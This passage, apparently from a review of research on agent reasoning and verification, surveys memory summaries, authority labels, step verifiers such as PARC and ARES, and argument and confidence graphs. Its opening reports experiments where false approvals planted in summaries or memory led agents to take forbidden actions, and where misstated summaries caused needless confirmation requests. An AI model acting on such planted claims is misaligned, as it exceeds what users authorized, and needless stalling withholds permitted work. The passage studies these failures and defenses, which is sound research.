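Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, studied summaries that misstated what an agent was allowed to do. Each task had a ledger of the true permissions, so Chu could rerun the agent from the moment of compaction with one part of the summary changed. When Chu planted a false approval, the agent took the forbidden action in 53 of 142 runs. Adding the true permissions to the end of the summary lowered the count only to 42. Replacing the false sentence with neutral filler lowered it to 1. A false claim can therefore keep much of its influence even when the same summary includes the correction.

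Removing the false claim did little to fix a different kind of error. Sometimes an agent had asked to act on the wrong item and been refused, and its summary then said that the action needed approval. Agents asked for needless confirmation in 197 of 236 such runs with the original summary and in 190 after Chu neutralized the sentence, probably because they still lacked the correct information. Stating the true permission, including the item it applied to, reduced this to 48. Correction worked best here, but it requires a reliable record of the truth.

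Labels can work well when they specify what the agent may do with a claim. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave seven models stored claims that came either from the user or from a source that could not authorize the requested action.

| What accompanied the claim | Unauthorized actions | Authorized tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Its source, named in the text | 40.5% | 53.6% |
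| A general warning about unreliable memory | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| A label for its authority | 5.8% | 53.9% |

The general warning blocked legitimate and unauthorized actions about equally. This result is a reason to doubt the approach of Hermes, an agent system that starts every summary with a notice to treat it as background, not instructions.

The authority labels were far more selective, and they also worked much better than the "unverified" label did in most models in Kwon's memory experiment, possibly because "unendorsed" rules out an action, while "unverified" leaves the agent to decide how much doubt is too much. The labels in this test were always right, but in a complete system a model also assigned them accurately enough to cut unauthorized actions from 16.9% to zero. Authority is simpler than support, though, because a user can authorize a payment outright, whereas the evidence about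 the heater only makes its role more or less likely.

The evidence for labels is weaker for ordinary conclusions. Woolford and Suzuki also tested a compaction method that keeps the agent's visible words verbatim, adds guidance to treat them as earlier claims, and lets the agent search the removed history. The agent kept its plan in 24 of 35 runs with the guidance and 20 of 35 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The guidance did change what agents looked up. With it, 8 of 37 searches were about the design or earlier decisions, compared with none without it.

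A label also has to last through the next compaction. In a small pilot, Kwon had a model restore the qualifications missing from 8 of 10 notes. None of the final results changed, because the model that compressed the notes removed the qualifications again.

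## Verifiers that check each step against premises that have held up

A model that rewrites its notes can easily drop a warning attached to a claim. Another approach is to record the reasons for each claim, so that a program can look them up when one fails. *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) describes an early program that does this by attaching a justification to each of its beliefs. When a belief changes, the program rechecks which of the beliefs that depend on it still have support. Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) explains that reasoning programs need this because they have to make assumptions in order to act, and later discoveries may contradict those assumptions.

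If a meter showed that the household's heater used very little electricity, such a program would withdraw the claim that the heater caused the rise, and then the estimates of a $30 saving and a three-month payback. It would keep any belief that had another justification, so the prediction of a smaller bill would stand if the supplier had announced a price cut.

Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, found that language models often abandon a conclusion when one reason for it is withdrawn, even if another reason still supports it. They told ten open-weight models to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. All the models chose correctly. The researchers then withdrew the chosen candidate's priority and asked again. The new answers were right 93.1% of the time when another candidate had the highest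 score, but only 46.7% of the time when the original candidate had it and the answer should have stayed the same. In many cases, the models apparently rejected the original candidate just because it had lost priority.

Writing out brief reasoning raised accuracy in the unchanged cases to 74.5%. Telling five of the models to review the remaining evidence raised it by 8.6 points on this task, but by an average of 3.2 points across four tasks. Training on such cases helped much more, but the improvement carried over only modestly to other kinds of task.

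### Linking each step to its premises

A chain of thought has no built-in record of which steps depend on which, so a verifier has to reconstruct one. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) do this for written solutions to mathematics problems, and call the result a premise-augmented reasoning chain (PARC). A step's premises are the smallest set of earlier steps needed to verify it, with the question counted as a step.

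The method has three stages:

1. A language model reads the question, the solution so far and the next step, and lists that step's premises.
2. The model checks the step for mathematical errors with only the step in view. It then checks for logical errors with only the step and its premises in view.
3. A program follows the premise links through the solution. If a step passed both checks but has a faulty premise, the program marks it as an inherited error.

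In the household's answer, the saving depends on the $60 rise and the claim about the heater. The payback time depends on the saving and the price of the timer. If the second stage rejects the claim about the heater, the program marks the saving and the payback time as errors inherited from that claim rather than as separate mistakes.

The first stage works well with large models. In the table, recall is the share of a step's true premises that the model listed, and precision is the share of listed premises that were true ones.

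| Model | Recall, GSM8K | Recall, MATH | Precision, GSM8K | Precision, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 97.6% | 96.8% | 81.3% | 69.8% |
| GPT-4o | 94.4% | 89.8% | 85.9% | 69.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 95.4% | 88.6% | 84.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.2% | 69.3% | 72.5% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.5% | 59.7% | 67.4% | 55.9% |

Asking about one pair of steps at a time raised GPT-4o's recall on correct GSM8K solutions from 93.7% to 99.0% but lowered its precision from 89.4% to 75.3%, because the model also listed steps that mattered only indirectly.

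Mukherjee and colleagues consider recall more important than precision, since a missing premise can make a step impossible to verify, while an extra one does no harm in the second stage. An extra premise can do harm in the third stage, where the program will mark a sound step as an inherited error if the model has wrongly linked it to a faulty one. On MATH, about three in ten of the links that Llama-3.1-70B proposed were unnecessary.

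### What the links add to error detection

To test the whole method, the researchers collected right and wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B. They also had GPT-4o insert errors into some of the right solutions and adjust the later steps to match. Each model then labeled every step as correct, faulty or inherited. For comparison, each model also labeled the steps while seeing the whole solution up to that point. OpenAI's o1-preview supplied the reference labels. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples by hand and disagreed with 4 of o1-preview's premise labels and 5 of its error labels.

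The paper reports accuracy gains of 6 to 16 percentage points. Most of its detailed results are in or near that range, but Qwen2.5-72B gained 17 points on GSM8K and Llama-3.1-8B lost 5 on MATH. The next table shows where the gain came from in wrong GSM8K solutions.

| Model and what it saw | Correct steps | Faulty steps | Inherited errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, whole solution so far | 96.8% | 60.9% | 12.0% |
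| Llama-3.1-70B, premises only | 88.8% | 75.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o, whole solution so far | 95.8% | 48.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o, premises only | 94.2% | 55.1% | 44.9% |

PARC improved accuracy most on inherited errors, which are valid steps that rest on a bad one. In PARC, a program marks these steps by following the links between steps and their premises, whereas in the comparison the model had to notice them by itself. Much of the benefit therefore probably comes from following the links rather than from better judgment of single steps. The program still depends on that judgment, because it can only trace errors that the model has found.

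The method also raises more false alarms. In correct MATH solutions, Llama-3.1-70B labeled 96.2% of steps correctly when given the whole solution, but only 77.9% when given the premises alone. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.6% to 91.8%. If the labels go back to the model that wrote the solution, false alarms could lead it to discard good work, as every model did in response to Theron's planted doubts.

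Inserted errors were easier to find than natural ones. Given only the premises, GPT-4o reached 86.7% on GSM8K solutions with inserted errors and 65.2% on solutions that Llama got wrong on its own. Results based on inserted errors, which are common in this field, may therefore be too optimistic.

### How much context a verifier needs

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Graph of Verification*, argue that extracting premises from ordinary prose is unreliable. Their verifier checks a solution one paragraph at a time, reading each paragraph with all the earlier ones it has accepted, and stops at the first error it finds. They tested it on ProcessBench. The score in the table is the harmonic mean of the share of sound solutions that the verifier accepted and the share of faulty ones in which it found the first error, so a verifier has to do well on both to get a high score.

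| Model and problems | Whole solution at once | PARC | Accepted paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 47.3 | 47.0 | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 34.6 | 43.3 | 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, GSM8K | 75.6 | 74.1 | 80.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH | 60.7 | 66.5 | 75.2 |

PARC's code was not yet available, so Fang and colleagues took its figures from its developers' public reply to reviewers rather than running a side-by-side test. It is also unclear whether premise extraction explains the gap. When Mukherjee and colleagues replaced Qwen2.5-72B's own premises with the reference ones, its accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 80.56% to 80.58%.

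Stopping at the first error avoids the problem of inherited errors, but leaves all later steps unchecked. In a long research task, much of the later work may not depend on the mistake, and links from each step to its premises make it possible to keep that work.

Less context clearly helps when a solution makes explicit which earlier results each step uses. In another test by Fang and colleagues, each solution added neighboring numbers in a row to form a shorter row, and repeated this until one number remained. With eight numbers, this takes 28 additions. About half of the solutions had a wrong digit in one sum. Qwen2.5-72B scored 49.5 when it read the whole solution and 98.1 when it checked one addition at a time.

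More recent work builds on premise links. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) uses GPT-5 and instructions very similar to PARC's to build a tree of premises for people who inspect a solution interactively. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026), the model also states its confidence, from 0 to 1, that a step uses a given premise, and leaves out links below 0.3. This could reduce the harm from unnecessary links, but it doesn't measure confidence that the premise is true. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) warns that links need particular care where several lines of reasoning meet, because a single wrong link there can spoil the final answer.

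Agents that search for information need further checks. *Where Search Agents Go Off the Rails* (2026) recommends checking the reasoning against both the question and the retrieved documents, and checking the documents against the question. A step can follow from a document and still do the wrong task. The agent that sent Leslie every movie in the note copied the list accurately but ignored Leslie's request.

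### Passing on doubt as well as errors

PARC passes on a verdict about each step but no measure of how doubtful the step is. If the model accepts "the heater is probably responsible" as a reasonable inference, the step counts as correct, and later steps can use it as though it were certain. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called ARES (Autoregressive Reasoning Entailment Stability) that can pass on partial doubt.

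ARES needs a chain of reasoning that someone has already split into claims. The base claims come from the question or its context, and each has a given probability of being sound. The derived claims are the model's own steps. ARES also needs an entailment model, which rates from 0 to 1 how strongly a set of premises supports a claim. This can be an ordinary language model with a suitable prompt. The method then works as follows:

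1. Keep or drop each base claim at random, according to its probability.
2. Have the entailment model rate the first derived claim against the base claims that remain.
3. Keep the derived claim with a probability equal to its rating. A claim rated 0.9 has a 90% chance of staying.
4. Rate each later claim in the same way, using only the claims that have survived so far.
5. Repeat the whole process many times and average the ratings that each claim received.

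Suppose A is a base claim that holds with probability 0.8. The entailment model rates B at 0.9 if A is among the premises and at 0.1 if it is not. It rates C at 0.95 with B and at 0.05 without. There are four possible runs:

| A | B | Probability of the run | Rating of B | Rating of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Kept | Dropped | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
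| Dropped | Kept | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| Dropped | Dropped | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

Over many runs, the average ratings approach these values:

score of B = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

score of C = 0.74 × 0.95 + 0.26 × 0.05 = 0.716

A checker that assumes B is true would score C at 0.95, even if new evidence lowered the probability of A to 0.2. In that case, ARES would lower B's score to 0.26 and C's to 0.284.

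ARES can also account for alternative support. If the supplier has announced a price cut, the prediction of a smaller bill can still get a high rating, because the announcement remains among the premises in runs that drop the claim about the heater. PARC would mark that prediction as an inherited error if the model had derived it from the heater claim.

It is safer to read an ARES score as a measure of how well the surviving premises support a claim than as the probability that the claim is true, because dropping a premise is different from assuming that it is false. In the first section's example, the bill had a 0.3 probability of falling if the heater was not to blame, but a 0.66 probability if nobody knew the cause. Suppose an entailment model rated the smaller bill at 0.9 with the heater claim and, correctly, at 0.66 without it. If ARES kept the heater claim in 60% of runs, the average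 would be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.66 = 0.80, above the correct 0.66. You and colleagues also distinguish a claim that does not follow from its premises from one that is false.

### How many runs it takes

An exact calculation would have to cover every combination of kept and dropped claims. With ten base claims, the tenth derived claim has 19 claims before it, which gives 524,288 combinations. You and colleagues prove that a much smaller random sample of N runs is enough if:

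N ≥ ln(2m / δ) / (2ε²)

Here m is the number of derived claims, ε is the largest error the user will tolerate in a score, and δ is the accepted chance that at least one score has a larger error. For m = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives ln(200) / 0.02, or 265 runs.

The bound follows from Hoeffding's inequality. For N independent ratings between 0 and 1, the chance that their average is off by at least ε is at most 2 × exp(−2Nε²). Adding up this chance for all m claims and requiring the total to be at most δ gives the formula. The number of runs therefore grows slowly with the length of the chain, and 100 steps need only 381 runs. Greater precision requires many more runs. Halving the tolerance to 0.05 raises the number for ten steps to 1,060.

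In practice, many runs produce the same set of surviving claims, so the software can reuse earlier ratings. You et al. needed between 3% and 31% of the ratings the formula implies. A tolerance of 0.4, which requires only 17 runs for ten steps, hardly changed the results on their synthetic data.

### How well the scores find errors

The researchers marked a claim as unsound if its score fell below a threshold, which they chose using part of the labeled data. They measured success by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for sound and unsound steps. F1 combines precision and recall, and the best possible score is 1. The table shows the results with GPT-4o-mini as the entailment model. The alternative methods rated each claim against all earlier claims, rated it against the base claims alone, or had the model judge every step of the solution at once.

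| Benchmark | ARES | All earlier claims | Base claims only | Whole solution at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaimTrees | 0.903 | 0.491 | 0.619 | 0.628 |
| CaptainCookRecipes | 0.633 | 0.428 | 0.589 | 0.530 |
| DeltaBench | 0.708 | 0.699 | 0.594 | 0.381 |
| PRMBench | 0.640 | 0.596 | 0.484 | 0.643 |

ARES did best on ClaimTrees, which You and colleagues built to test inherited errors. Each problem gives a starting symbol and a set of rules, such as "from H3, derive AZ". The solution applies one rule after another, but one rule it uses is not on the list, so every later claim is unsound. In one example, the solution used a nonexistent rule to get from AZ to SG, then a real rule to get from SG to C6. The checker that was given all earlier claims rated the second step 1.00 because "now I have SG" was among its premises. ARES rated the step 0.00 because it had already dropped that claim.

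ARES's advantage grew as the chains got longer. In a version that always kept the base claims, ARES scored 0.87 on chains of 5 steps and 0.89 on chains of 50, while the score for judging the whole solution at once fell from 0.80 to 0.39.

ARES's large advantage on ClaimTrees does not carry over to more natural reasoning. On PRMBench, a set of mathematical solutions, judging the whole solution at once did as well as ARES when both used GPT-4o-mini, and better when both used Qwen3-4B, scoring 0.675 to ARES's 0.636. On DeltaBench, which has long reasoning chains, ARES with GPT-4o-mini scored slightly higher than the checker that saw all earlier claims, but the difference could be due to chance.

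You et al. suggest that errors in these sets seldom spread and that the labels do not always mark the ones that do. When they inserted errors that no later step relied on into ClaimTrees, the other checkers that used all the premises did about as well as ARES. People also disagree about how to label a valid step from a false premise. PARC marks every such step. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about sound recordings, marks a step as wrong if it uses the earlier error to advance the argument, but not if it only restates the error. Where the labels leave out inherited errors, a verifier that tracks them will seem to raise false alarms.

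Whether a detailed check is worthwhile also depends on its purpose. According to *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026), verifiers that judge a whole solution remain hard to beat in mathematics when the main aim is to decide whether to accept it. ARES may have an advantage even there. You et al. had each method choose between an original PRMBench solution and an altered, incorrect version by rating only the final step. ARES chose the original 66% of the time. None of the other methods did so more than 31% of the time, which is below chance, perhaps because they often rated both final steps equally and ties didn't count as successes. When the methods used the average rating of all steps instead, the checker that saw all earlier claims chose the original 79% of the time and ARES 73%.

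### Using trained step verifiers

The entailment model can also be a process reward model, which is a language model trained to rate individual reasoning steps. You et al. tested one designed for mathematics. On ten-step ClaimTrees, its macro-F1 was 0.594 when used alone and 0.733 inside ARES. On PRMBench, it scored slightly higher alone (0.749) than inside ARES (0.736).

The meaning of such a model's ratings depends on its training labels. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) describes several sources of labels. For PRM800K, people judged whether each step was correct. Math-Shepherd instead estimates a step's correctness from whether continuations from that point can reach the right final answer. This is cheaper than human labeling, but it measures whether a model can still succeed, not whether the step is supported. If a model guesses that the heater is responsible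 and later corrects itself, the guess may get a good label. A model trained on such labels could supply ARES with high ratings for poorly supported claims.

Another trained verifier, CRM, models where a solution first becomes invalid and uses the chain rule of probability to connect the steps with the final outcome. This resembles calculating confidence in a whole chain from the confidence in each step given the earlier ones. CRM measures something different from ARES, which can still give a claim a high score when an earlier step is doubtful but irrelevant to that claim.

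### What the guarantee does not cover

The guarantee in ARES covers only sampling error. With 265 runs and ten steps, there is at least a 90% chance that every score is within 0.1 of the value the same entailment model would produce after unlimited runs. If the model overrates a step, more runs only give a more precise estimate of the overrated value. If it rates the claim about the heater at 0.95 because the rise began in November, the later scores will include only 5% doubt about that claim, although the evidence warrants far more.

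ARES depends heavily on its entailment model. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with Qwen3-4B, which often accepted claims that did not follow, lowered the macro-F1 of ARES from 0.903 to 0.723 on ClaimTrees and from 0.708 to 0.498 on DeltaBench. With Qwen3-4B, the best alternative to ARES scored 0.579 on DeltaBench.

The ratings are also coarse. In one version, the entailment model outputs one of seven phrases, and software converts "likely" to 0.8 and "very likely" to 1.0, so a "very likely" claim adds no doubt to the conclusions that depend on it. Fifty such claims in a row could all score 1, even if each had a small chance of being wrong. This is the "as if" mistake from the first section, but it affects only the highest rating.

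Someone also has to supply the probabilities of the base claims, because ARES offers no way to work them out. In the main experiments, You and colleagues gave every base claim a probability of 0.95, mainly to avoid overwhelming the entailment model with premises, not to estimate how reliable each claim was. In real use, a meter reading should get a higher probability than a neighbor's opinion. ARES also cannot find an error inside a single claim.

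PARC and ARES check only the written argument, which may not reflect how the model reached its answer. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* acknowledges this limit and treats its graph as a product of the model, not as a representation of the model's hidden reasoning.

ARES does not appear to have a direct successor from 2026. A natural next step would be to combine it with PARC, so that the entailment model could rate each claim against only those of its premises that had held up. This would shorten the prompts, but a missing link between a claim and a premise would lower the scores of sound claims. The links would also have to include alternative support, such as the price cut, to avoid withdrawing claims that are still supported.

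### Proofs that a computer can check

A computer can check every inference exactly, without the entailment model's mistakes, if the theorem and its proof are written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows by the rules of logic. In terms of ARES, every rating is then 0 or 1, and a single run is enough. An accepted proof of 10,000 steps is as certain as an accepted proof of ten.

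The formal statement may still not express what its author meant. Lean would reject a proof in which a sign error made a step invalid, but if the error were in a definition or in the theorem itself, Lean could accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. Someone could also prove in Lean that if the heater caused a $60 rise, and halving its use would save half of that, a $90 timer would pay for itself in three months. The proof would be correct, but the timer might still be useless, because the claim about the heater is only an assumption and no proof can show how much electricity the heater consumed.

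In the *LLM2Cert* (2026) system, a language model proposes a certificate, a mathematical object that establishes some property if it meets certain conditions. Lean proofs show that the conditions imply the property. For each candidate certificate, the system then uses Lean or an automatic logic solver to prove that it meets the conditions. The system keeps the candidate and the target statements fixed while it searches for a proof, so it can't succeed by proving something easier. People still have to decide whether the formal property is the one they care about.

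Translation into formal language has also been a practical obstacle. Zhang, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026) point out in *DAG-Math* that experts have to do this work in advance for problems that require a final answer. They propose a compromise in which the model writes ordinary language but states the premises of every step. They count a solution as perfect reasoning only if its answer is right and every step before the answer is used in a later step. This test reveals detours and abandoned attempts that scoring only the final answer would miss. But a solution can pass and still contain a weak inference, so passing gives much less assurance than a Lean proof.

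## Argument graphs that compute confidence in a conclusion

An argument map records both what supports a conclusion and what counts against it, which a chain of reasoning often leaves out. It is a diagram in which each claim is a node, and each link marks one claim as supporting or attacking another. In a map of the household's problem, the central claim would be that the heater caused the rise. "The rise began in the month they bought the heater" supports it, and "the refrigerator is old and may be failing" attacks it. If a repairer had recently tested the refrigerator and found nothing wrong, that claim would attack the refrigerator claim and so indirectly support the heater claim.

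*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a web tool that uses a language model to draw such maps. Its map for the claim "Ukraine will join the EU before 2030" has seven nodes: the claim, one argument for it, one against it, and one argument for and one against each of those two.

If every node also has a number for its strength, software can calculate how strongly the arguments together support the central claim. The person or model reading the map no longer has to combine the arguments, the step that people in the experiments on multistage inference got wrong.

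### Weighing arguments for and against a claim

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, built a system that does this in three steps:

1. A language model writes one argument for a claim and one against it. In a deeper version, it also writes an argument for and against each of those.
2. The model gives each argument a base score between 0 and 1 for how convincing it is on its own.
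3. A fixed rule called DF-QuAD (discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate) combines the scores. The system judges the claim true if the result is above 0.5.

DF-QuAD first merges all the supporters of a claim into a single strength S:

S = 1 − (1 − s_1) × (1 − s_2) × …

It merges the attackers into a strength A in the same way. If there are no supporters or no attackers, that side's strength is zero. The rule then moves the claim's own base score b towards 1 or 0, depending on which side is stronger:

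strength = b + (1 − b) × (S − A), if S is at least A

strength = b − b × (A − S), if A is greater than S

If the heater claim has a base score of 0.5, a supporter at 0.8 and an attacker (the refrigerator argument) at 0.4, its strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.7. In a deeper map, the calculation starts with the outermost arguments. If the repairer's test attacks the refrigerator argument with a strength of 0.5, that argument falls from 0.4 to 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the heater claim rises to 0.8.

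This strength differs from the probabilities in the first section because the model is prompted for a single base score that covers both whether an argument is true and how well it supports the claim. The calculation in the first section needed separate values for the probability of the premise and the probability of the conclusion with and without it. DF-QuAD also gives the same result for weak and strong conflicting evidence. A supporter and an attacker leave the claim at 0.5 whether both are at 0.1 or both are at 0.9.

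Freedman and colleagues tested the system on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. The claims came from questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulClaim), questions that combine several facts (StrategyClaim) and medical exams (MedClaim). The table gives the accuracy of two of the eight models with one argument on each side.

| Claims and model | Chain of thought | Model's confidence in the claim | Arguments only, base score 0.5 | Arguments, with the model's confidence as base score |
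|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulClaim, GPT-4o mini | 79% | 79% | 74% | 81% |
| StrategyClaim, GPT-4o mini | 75% | 74% | 66% | 74% |
| MedClaim, GPT-4o mini | 72% | 71% | 62% | 71% |
| MedClaim, GPT-4o | 85% | 82% | 74% | 83% |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that the system is about as accurate as a chain of thought. But the accuracies in the last column depend heavily on the model's direct judgment of the claim, which no argument in the map explains. Adding the arguments to that judgment changed accuracy by at most 2 points in these four rows, and at most 4 points in either direction across all the models. When the answer was based on the arguments alone, accuracy was lower than with a chain of thought, by 5 to 10 points for GPT-4o mini and 11 points for GPT-4o.

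The main advantage of the map is that people can correct it. In one example, a model wrongly judged a claim false because it had given a fallacious attacking argument a base score of 0.9. Lowering that score to 0.5 changed the verdict to true. DF-QuAD guarantees that raising the score of an argument for a claim never weakens the claim, a guarantee people don't have when they argue with a chatbot.

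### Getting better base scores

The result can only be as good as the base scores. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways to obtain these scores. The simplest is to ask the model for a number. The other three have the model write ten versions of an argument and measure how closely the versions agree in meaning.

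Asking the model for a number gave the highest accuracy in 25 of 36 combinations of model, claims and settings, and was never significantly worse than the best method. In some combinations where the arguments alone decided the verdict, one of the sampling methods was no better than guessing. The models were small and each test ran once, but most of the larger differences in accuracy were in the same direction.

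Zhou and colleagues suggest that agreement between long arguments is hard to measure. A more basic problem is that agreement, like UProp's estimate, reflects what the model tends to write, not how strong the evidence is.

Another problem with asking a model for a number is that the numbers bunch together. In one debate that *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026) examines, the scores averaged 0.83 with a spread of only 0.05. If a supporting argument scores 0.85 and an attacking one 0.80, the claim scores 0.525, so changing either argument's score by a few hundredths can reverse the verdict. *ART* (2026) instead has arguments for and against a claim compete in pairs and calculates their strengths from the results. It was more accurate than the original system in most of its tests.

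Another option is to train the model. In *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026), Freedman, Dejl and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-8B to write arguments and another to score them. They didn't need to label the strength of each argument, because DF-QuAD shows how each base score affects the claim's final strength. If a true claim gets a final strength of only 0.7, training raises the scores of its supporting arguments and lowers those of its attacking arguments. They trained the argument-writing copy with reinforcement learning, giving higher rewards when the claim's final strength was closer to the right range.

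The system could write any number of arguments. It called a claim false if its strength was at most 1/3, true if it was at least 2/3, and uncertain in between. The claim's base score was always 0.5. The table gives accuracy on 750 claims from existing collections and on AVeriTeC, a set of 1,746 real-world claims on which the three verdicts count equally.

| System | 750 claims | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|
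| Untrained writer, every argument scored 0.5 | 55.5% | 40.5% |
| Untrained writer and scorer | 58.5% | 40.6% |
| Trained writer, untrained scorer | 59.1% | 42.6% |
| Untrained writer, trained scorer | 67.7% | 46.0% |
| Trained writer and scorer | 66.8% | 45.8% |
| Direct answer without training | 63.5% | 45.4% |
| Direct answer with the better of two kinds of training | 65.9% | 48.5% |

When every argument has a score of 0.5, the verdict depends only on how many arguments the model wrote on each side. The untrained scorer improved on this count by 3 points on one set and hardly at all on the other. Training the scorer helped much more than training the writer, and training both was no better than training the scorer alone.

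However, training made the scorer in the table worse at judging the arguments themselves. The researchers had GPT-5 write sets of four arguments, ranked from best to worst. The correlation between the scores and this ranking fell from 0.88 before training to 0.71 after. Adding ranked arguments and paraphrases to the training raised the correlation to 0.92 but lowered accuracy on the 750 claims to 58.4%. The synthetic training arguments may be partly responsible. Still, the scores that best predicted the verdict were not the ones that best reflected the strength of each argument. Similarly, a probe can predict a model's answer without tracking the support for it.

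### Splitting success into conditions

An agent's work often succeeds only if several things are all true, so weighing arguments for and against does not suit it well. King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, use a different kind of graph to estimate whether an agent has accomplished its task. They borrowed the structure from assurance cases, in which safety engineers argue from evidence that a system is safe. The method has four steps:

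1. A language model starts with the claim that the agent succeeded. It splits this into sub-claims that are each necessary and together sufficient, and restates general claims in terms of the task. It can go down up to five levels.
2. The model attaches evidence from the run to each end claim, meaning a claim that it has not split or restated further. It cites the steps involved and marks whether the evidence supports the claim, undermines it or leaves it unverified.
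3. In a separate request for each end claim, a model states the probability that the claim is true. It sees the evidence for that claim and a shortened record of the run.
4. Software multiplies these probabilities.

Suppose an agent has to fix a function that calculates averages. An off-by-one bug makes the function skip the last number in a list, so it returns 1.5 for the list 1, 2, 3. The graph splits success into two claims, "the reported bug has been resolved" and "no new defects were introduced". The first claim then becomes the requirement that the corrected loop processes every intended position exactly once.

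At step 14 the agent ran the repaired function and got the expected output, which supports the claim about the loop. In steps 20 to 25 it tried to run the project's tests but gave up because a required package would not install, so the claim about new defects remains unverified. If the loop claim gets 0.95 and the claim about new defects gets 0.80, confidence in success is 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76. A user can see that most of the doubt comes from the tests that did not run.

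The model is prompted to judge how likely an unverified claim is, rather than treat it as false. The scores therefore reflect both the evidence from the run and the model's general expectations about such tasks.

### Good calibration with weak ranking

King and colleagues tested the method on 2,094 agent runs on three benchmarks. The agents succeeded in 73% of runs on SWE-Bench Verified (real software problems), 39% on EnterpriseOps-Gym (office workflows) and 49% on SkillsBench (long tasks with written instructions called skills). In the table, the gap is the average difference in percentage points between confidence and success rate. Every method used Qwen-3.8 27B.

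| Method | SWE-Bench: gap | AUROC | EnterpriseOps: gap | AUROC | SkillsBench: gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a confidence | 18 | 0.66 | 49 | 0.60 | 41 | 0.65 |
| Ask, with advice to reason as a graph | 18 | 0.66 | 46 | 0.62 | 38 | 0.63 |
| Token probabilities of the last action | 10 | 0.47 | 22 | 0.61 | 16 | 0.46 |
| Confidence Reasoning Graph | 9 | 0.57 | 13 | 0.62 | 11 | 0.65 |

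The graph had the smallest gap on all three benchmarks. The token-probability method had a gap almost as small on SWE-Bench Verified, but it ranked runs slightly worse than chance on that benchmark and on SkillsBench. Its confidence on SWE-Bench Verified averaged 0.69 and hardly varied, so it was well calibrated mainly because it stayed near the overall success rate.

This also applies to the graph, to a lesser degree. On SWE-Bench Verified it ranked runs less well than simply asking for a confidence. Its Brier scores on the three benchmarks were 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24. Using each benchmark's success rate as the confidence for every run would score about 0.20, 0.24 and 0.25. So the graph mainly gets the general level of confidence about right without being given the success rate. This is useful on a new kind of task, where that rate is still unknown, but the graph adds little information about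 which runs failed.

A further test on software problems, with the agent systems Codex and Claude Code, gave similar results. The gap fell from 19 points to 5 and 11, but on the Claude Code runs the graph's AUROC was 0.54, compared with 0.64 for asking the model directly for its confidence.

King and colleagues also tested versions of the method with parts removed, using separate development tasks. Telling the model to reason as a graph left a gap of 38 points. Having it build the graph and then give one overall confidence left 35 points, and scoring each end claim and multiplying the scores left 10. They therefore credit the improvement to scoring claims separately and to the way the software combines the scores, not to the graph alone.

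Another of their tests suggests that multiplication matters more than separate scoring. On the office workflows in the development data, they kept the graphs and the scores of the end claims the same and changed only the rule for combining the scores. The gap was 51 points with the average score, 28 with the lowest score and 13 with the product. The average ranked runs slightly better than the product, with an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.67. So the separate scores were still far too high, and the product corrected this by lowering the result with each additional claim.

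This can make the estimate too cautious. In one run, an agent successfully enrolled an employee in health insurance. The claims about the main task had scores between 0.93 and 0.96, which multiplied to 0.71, and claims about data integrity and company policy reduced the estimate to 0.58.

In another successful run, the agent first entered a status that the system rejected, then corrected it. The graph recorded the rejection but left out the correction. The claim about company policy received a confidence of 0.10, and confidence in the whole run fell to 0.08. A user who traced the low score back to that step could find the correction and overrule the estimate.

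An estimate costs 4 to 7 cents with Qwen. The runs themselves cost an average of 15 cents on the office workflows and about a dollar on each of the other benchmarks.

### Counting the same evidence twice

DF-QuAD and the product both treat their inputs as independent. When the inputs share evidence, DF-QuAD tends to overstate confidence in the conclusion, while the product tends to understate it.

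Suppose the heater claim has two supporters, "the bill rose in the month they bought the heater" and "the bill was normal until the heater arrived". Each has a score of 0.6, but both describe the same coincidence in the same bills. DF-QuAD treats them as separate evidence and combines their scores into 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. With a base score of 0.5 and no attackers, adding the second supporter raises the heater claim's score from 0.80 to 0.92, although it provides no new information. A third restatement, also scored 0.6, would raise it to 0.97.

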